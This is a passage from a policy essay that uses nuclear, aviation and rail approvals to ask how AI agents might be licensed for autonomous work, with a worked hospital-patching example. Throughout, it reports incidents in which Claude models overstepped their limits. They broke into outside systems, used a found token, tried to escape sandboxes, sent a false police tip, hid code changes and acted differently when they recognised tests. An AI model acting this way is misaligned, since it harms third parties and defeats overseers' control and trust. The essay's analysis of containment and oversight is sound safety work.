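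The regulators' decisions depend more on what happens if nobody acts than on the amount of testing. Regulators accepted NuScale's crew after six trials, but tests with 14 airline crews did not persuade them to let one pilot fly alone during cruise. If nobody intervenes, a NuScale reactor should cool itself, but an airliner will eventually run out of fuel.

Trains fit this pattern less well. A moving train can usually brake to a safe stop, but the FRA kept the two-person crew because it wanted the railways to prove that one person was as safe as two.

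### Seven tests from the eight cases

Most of the regulators' questions come down to these:

1. Has the applicant accounted for every task the person did? This includes minor duties like the truck driver's triangles, and the second opinion that the reactor advisor gave.
2. Does the system have a safe fallback state, and does it reach that state without help?
3. Is there enough time for a person to notice a problem and deal with it?
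4. Did the system pass trials under the hardest plausible conditions, with the pass mark set in advance?
5. Has someone independent of the applicant checked the evidence, and can someone independent catch the system's mistakes in use?
6. Which changes to the design or its use void the approval?
7. Can a person still stop the system?

The NuScale review came closest to applying all seven tests. Other regulators skipped some that seem essential. The FMCSA never had to test Aurora's driving software, and Utah set no pass mark for Doctronic. A developer who can't pass every test may therefore be no worse off than companies that already have permission. But these omissions were weaknesses, and regulators have no reason to repeat them for AI agents.

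### How a general-purpose agent does on the tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several detailed accounts of its agents going wrong. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

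One incident shows how hard it is to account for every task. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police.

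The instructions had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A human tester would hardly have needed a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case. People bring this kind of restraint to a job, and it is even easier to overlook than a warning triangle because nobody writes it down.

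In most office work, the safe fallback is to stop and tell somebody, but agents don't reliably do this. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a serious problem for treating stopping as the equivalent of a reactor shutdown, because a reactor's control rods have no capacity to work around a shutdown.

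Sometimes the developer has also failed to provide a way to stop. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its target was no longer accessible. It tried to abandon the task but could not, and then broke into other organisations' systems. In total, it tried to abandon the task eight times. The model still behaved badly, but a working way to stop might have prevented the incident.

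The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. But a single command can take effect much faster. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and people then have time to respond only if someone has built it in, such as with a rule that deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days.

Agents are much easier to test over a large number of trials. A developer can run hundreds of copies at the same time and give each one a different emergency. Anthropic ran one simulated scenario 150 times to compare models, which would have been a huge programme for a reactor crew.

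Independent checking of AI agents is possible but patchy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its September assessment Anthropic conceded that its own checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. The setting was unusual, so the rate doesn't describe everyday use, but the result is evidence that outside tests can find what a developer has missed.

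Anthropic has also given METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to records and staff to investigate the September incidents. This is much better than relying on the company's account alone, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily, whereas NuScale had to answer the NRC's questions.

Software monitors can block some harmful actions and alert a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. They also miss some harmful actions, so a monitor is better as one layer of protection than as the only one.

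The last two tests are easier to meet in principle. A developer can name the exact model version, tools and permissions that an approval covers, and a computer can check that they haven't changed. A person can keep the power to cut off an agent's access. But cutting off access doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and Anthropic discovered the false police tip 72 days after Claude sent it.

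### Where the comparison with other machines breaks down

Reactor fuel slows its own chain reaction as it heats up. Language models have no similar internal mechanism, so an agent that has started on a harmful plan does not slow down as the plan gets worse. Physical limits still apply to the computers around it. For example, an agent can't send an email from a machine with no network connection. But those limits depend on how the computers are set up, and someone could remove this one by plugging in a cable.

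Any analysis that starts with a list of events is hard to apply to open-ended tasks. NuScale's risk analysis identified the two operator actions that mattered, but nobody can list everything an agent with a browser and a command line might do. Even a complete list of commands would be little help, because a sequence of commands that each look harmless can cause harm.

Frequent updates mean that evidence about an agent goes out of date quickly. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope, Anthropic measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system. The same assessment includes tests of whether models tried to get out of a restricted computing environment, known as a sandbox:

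| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably far higher than in normal work, but the differences are still informative. Mythos 5 was much worse than the older Opus 4.6 in the exercise, so a newer model isn't always safer. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the runs of the other scenario, so a model's good results on one task are weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

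Developers publish many such results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes assessments of honesty and of safety in agent tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. When testers had written part of the session in advance, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively 18 to 25 percent of the time. A regulator could judge Mythos Preview very differently depending on which of its two results it saw.

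Copies of a model also share its faults. Two human operators have usually had different careers and make somewhat different mistakes. If each misses one problem in 100, independently of the other, both will miss only one problem in 10,000. If two copies of one model check each other and miss the same problems, they will still miss one in 100. A different model might be a better checker, although it could have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

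The most awkward difference is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The Decoder reports on a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.95 at telling tests from real tasks in agent scenarios. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have behaved well on the real internet.

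The incident with Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt it. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while it was uploading a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed the package. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a model is safe only when it believes its surroundings are real, it needs to be good at recognizing when they are.

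NuScale's operators and the pilots in the A350 trial also knew they were in a simulator, so this problem isn't unique to AI. But people have run simulators for decades and can compare the results with performance in real control rooms and cockpits. Operators on trial also have an obvious reason to do well, so the results probably overstate how well they would do on the job. Nobody can say with confidence whether a new model will behave better or worse when it recognises a test.

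### Limits on permissions, reach and irreversible actions

If nothing inside the model reliably limits the harm, the limits have to come from its surroundings. This is the nearest substitute for inherent safety. A developer can restrict:

- permissions, meaning which commands the agent may run and whether it can read, change or delete data;
- reach, meaning which computers, accounts and outside addresses it can contact, and how many of them at a time;
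- irreversible actions, such as sending money, publishing software or erasing a backup, which the system can block, delay or hold for a person's approval.

The restrictions have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. In the four September incidents, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that after the cases in its October report, the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This was crude but sensible, because it does not depend on predicting what the model will do.

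These limits are less dependable than the physics of reactor fuel. They are more like the dampers in the hypothetical Part 53 reactor, which cool the plant unless someone leaves them shut. A network setting is easy to get wrong, so a developer who wants to meet the Part 53 standard should assume that someone eventually will get it wrong. A separate barrier, such as a machine with no route to the internet, would still contain the agent after such a mistake.

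An agent can also exceed its limits by using credentials it finds. In one case from October, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Nobody had given the agent permission to use the database, but the token worked anyway. An agent's access therefore extends to everything it can find credentials for, which may be much more than its owner approved.

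Restrictions also create work for people. An agent that can read email but not send it can do less damage, but a person has to send every reply. Limits are most useful where they prevent a lot of harm and add little work. Restricting deletion is often a good place to start, since few jobs require erasing something immediately and permanently.

### An agent that patches hospital servers

Suppose a hospital group wants an AI agent to install security updates, or patches, on each of its 300 servers once a month. That makes 3,600 patches a year. The servers hold appointments, scans and medication records.

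In the first plan, the agent gets an administrator's account with the right to delete files. One night a patch won't install because a disk is full. The agent finds a large folder labelled as an old backup, deletes it and completes the patch. But the folder held the only copy of last week's scans, which were waiting for transfer to the archive. There is no safe state to return to, and a technician who notices an hour later can't recover the scans.

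Suppose the hospital will accept one unrecoverable loss in 10,000 patches, or about one every three years at 3,600 patches a year. Under the 3/n bound from NuScale's trials, showing that losses are no more frequent than this would take 30,000 patches without a loss, or more than eight years of real use. One loss during that time would raise the number of patches needed to about 47,000.

Simulation is much faster. If a simulated patch takes 20 minutes, 30,000 of them take 10,000 hours, or about four days for 100 copies of the hospital's system. But if the 30,000 runs consist of 300 different situations repeated 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 trials. And if the agent recognises 95 percent of the trials as tests and is careful only in those, just the other 1,500 are evidence of how it would behave in the hospital. The upper bound on its failure rate is then one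 in 500. A new version of the model would also need a new set of trials.

The second plan restricts the agent. Before each patch, a backup system that the agent can't control takes a snapshot, a copy of the whole server. The agent may install only patches from an approved list, on no more than ten servers a night, just enough to cover all 300 in a month. It can't delete files or contact outside addresses. If a disk is full, it leaves the server alone and reports the problem. A separate program then tests the server and restores the snapshot if anything is wrong or the agent hasn't finished within 30 minutes.

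| Test | With deletion rights | With snapshots and capped scope |
|---|---|---|
| Every task accounted for | Agent decides what to do about surprises | Surprises go to a technician |
| Safe fallback state | None after a deletion | Server returns to its earlier state |
| Time margin | Seconds | Until the old snapshot expires |
| Trials | 30,000 clean patches | A few hundred patches and as many restorations |
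| Independent check | Agent reports its own success | Separate program tests the server |
| Conditions that void approval | Hard to specify | New model version, new permissions, a failed restoration |
| Power to stop | Can prevent the next loss only | Can also undo the last patch |

An unrecoverable loss now happens only if the agent damages a server and the restoration then fails. If the agent completes 300 patches without damage, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 percent. If the hospital also restores 300 snapshots without a failure, the upper bound on the restoration failure rate is 1 percent as well. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 for unrecoverable losses, using 600 trials instead of the 30,000 needed to test for that rate directly. The confidence that both bounds hold is slightly lower, at 90 percent or more.

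This works only if the failures are independent. If the agent had the password to the backup system, the same mistake could lead it to damage both a server and its snapshot, and the calculation could no longer include the second 1 percent. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and hiding changes to code, so the hospital should also keep its logs where the agent can't edit them.

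Snapshots don't protect against everything. A patch that corrupts drug doses might pass the automatic test and go unnoticed until the good snapshot has expired. Restoring a server also loses whatever nurses have entered since the snapshot, so the hospital should patch a spare server first and switch over once it works. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak of patient records, so the ban on outside connections matters as much as the ban on deletion.

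The agent still has to be fairly reliable. With a failure rate of 1 percent, it would break three servers a month, and even if each one were back within half an hour, the nurses would soon complain. The hospital should keep intensive care systems off the list until the agent's record is much better. Stopping is also risky, because an unpatched server remains open to attack. If reports of full disks pile up unread, the hospital becomes less safe even though the agent is behaving safely.

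The cap also has to apply to the supplier. If 1,000 hospitals use the same agent and each lets it patch ten servers a night, a bad update could break 10,000 servers before morning. A supplier that releases each update to a handful of hospitals first would discover the fault after perhaps 50 servers had broken.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law approaches the same problem from the person's side. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. Where it is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

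- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article does not require a human in the loop for every action, so a system may act first and leave people to intervene. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

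None of this applies yet. The EU adopted amendments in 2026 that are now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they move the duties for systems listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That annex covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties. The law firm Cobalt says one reason for the delay is that the technical standards and official guidelines are unfinished.

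Article 14 covers the power to stop better than most of the rules in the eight cases, because it requires the halt to leave the system in a safe state. The hospital's first plan would fail that requirement if the article applied, because stopping an agent after it has deleted the scans would not leave the system in a safe state. But whether the article applies depends mainly on what the AI is for, so an agent that maintains ordinary office servers could fall outside it however much freedom it had.

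The article is weaker on proof, because it requires nothing like the simulator trials of NuScale's crews. A company could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button without finding out whether they would press it in time. The unfinished standards could require a test of the overseers, which would be worth the trouble because it would not be expensive.

### What nuclear regulators have published on AI

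Nuclear regulators have started to think about AI in their own plants. The NRC's strategic plan on AI for 2023 to 2027 sorts possible uses by who makes the decision:

| Level | Name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insight | A person, with a machine's help |
| 2 | Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out a machine's recommendations |
| 3 | Operation | A machine, under a person's supervision |
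| 4 | Fully autonomous | A machine, without human intervention |

The NRC expects to scrutinize uses more closely the higher they are on the scale. This is reasonable, but the level alone is a poor guide to risk. Both versions of the hospital's agent could run at level 4, but only one can destroy patients' scans.

A September 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, looks at autonomy together with the consequences of a failure. An AI that schedules painters without supervision might need little scrutiny, while one that recommends when to shut down a cooling pump needs a great deal, even though an operator makes the decision. The paper also advises developers to manage the system over its whole life, including changes after it enters service.

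These documents are non-binding guidance. They also don't resolve the central difficulty, since neither sets a failure rate for an AI component or provides a way to prove one. Part 53 suggests how a plant might avoid this problem. If the reactor stays safe whatever the software does, the owner doesn't need to know exactly how often the software fails. The hospital's second plan uses the same idea on a much smaller scale.

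### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think no amount of testing would justify the last step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

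They compare the benefits and risks at each level and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Their most persuasive argument is about security. At the lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create a breach that nobody foresaw. The incidents of 2026 support this, since Claude got into systems that no one had intended it to access.

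Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. This is a good argument for keeping a person involved where a wrong decision would be catastrophic and there is time to check. It is less relevant to a server patch at 3 a.m., where the worst outcome may be half an hour without the appointment system.

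Some people argue that full autonomy would help science understand intelligence or make up for human error. Others argue that artificial general intelligence would need full autonomy and could help solve problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy. That seems too strong, because an agent that can write and run a small script to test a patch is more useful than one that can't.

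Much also depends on how the paper defines a fully autonomous agent. Its ranking includes any agent that writes and runs code, even one in a sealed test environment. But the paper also defines such agents as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent whose limits are enforced from outside. On that reading, the paper's objection might well not apply to the hospital's second plan, but it would apply to an agent that could remove its own limits. The regulators in the eight cases would probably all object to such an agent too.

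Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticizes the usual alternative, keeping a person in charge. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 40 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies can then make things worse by making a bad algorithm look respectable and giving its makers someone else to blame. Green has also pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review and little time, as Hindi reports in *Green* (2025).

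Several of the eight cases support this. Utah's reviewing doctors see only what Doctronic has gathered, and the captains in the A350 trial usually broke the rule to wait before acting. But Green studied government decisions about people, in which the overseer has to judge whether an algorithm got a case right. That is harder than noticing that a server is down and restoring it. The evidence is a reason to keep people involved but give them jobs they can do, and to test whether they do them.

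Green proposes a remedy close to what nuclear regulators already do. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the agency and treats the human overseer as one more component that might fail.

Others would grant autonomy gradually, through safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The hospital's agent might begin by recommending patches, then install them one at a time with a technician's approval, and later install ten a night by itself. Rio Tinto introduced its driverless trains in similar steps.

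Anthropic has published something close to a safety case for whole models. In its 2025 pilot risk report, the company argues that its models as of that summer did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report does not cover harm that people cause intentionally. Such a report gives outsiders an argument they can challenge, which is better than a general assurance. But it is much harder to argue that a model is safe in every job it might do than that one agent can safely patch one hospital's servers, and the incidents of 2026 show how much a developer's own checks can miss.

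Giving the agent more autonomy in steps has its own risks. While a technician approves every patch, their corrections may hide how the agent would behave alone, so the hospital has to record what the agent would have done without them. Each step also looks small compared with the one before, and a company that has already paid for the agent will want to take the next step. The hospital should therefore set a pass mark before it starts, which Utah did not do, and have someone other than the supplier count the failures.

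A safety case also needs rules for taking autonomy back. For example, if a restoration fails once, the agent could return to asking for approval on every patch until someone finds out why. A change of model could automatically have the same effect. This would inconvenience a supplier that releases a new version every few weeks, but it would also give it a reason to make the tests quick to repeat.
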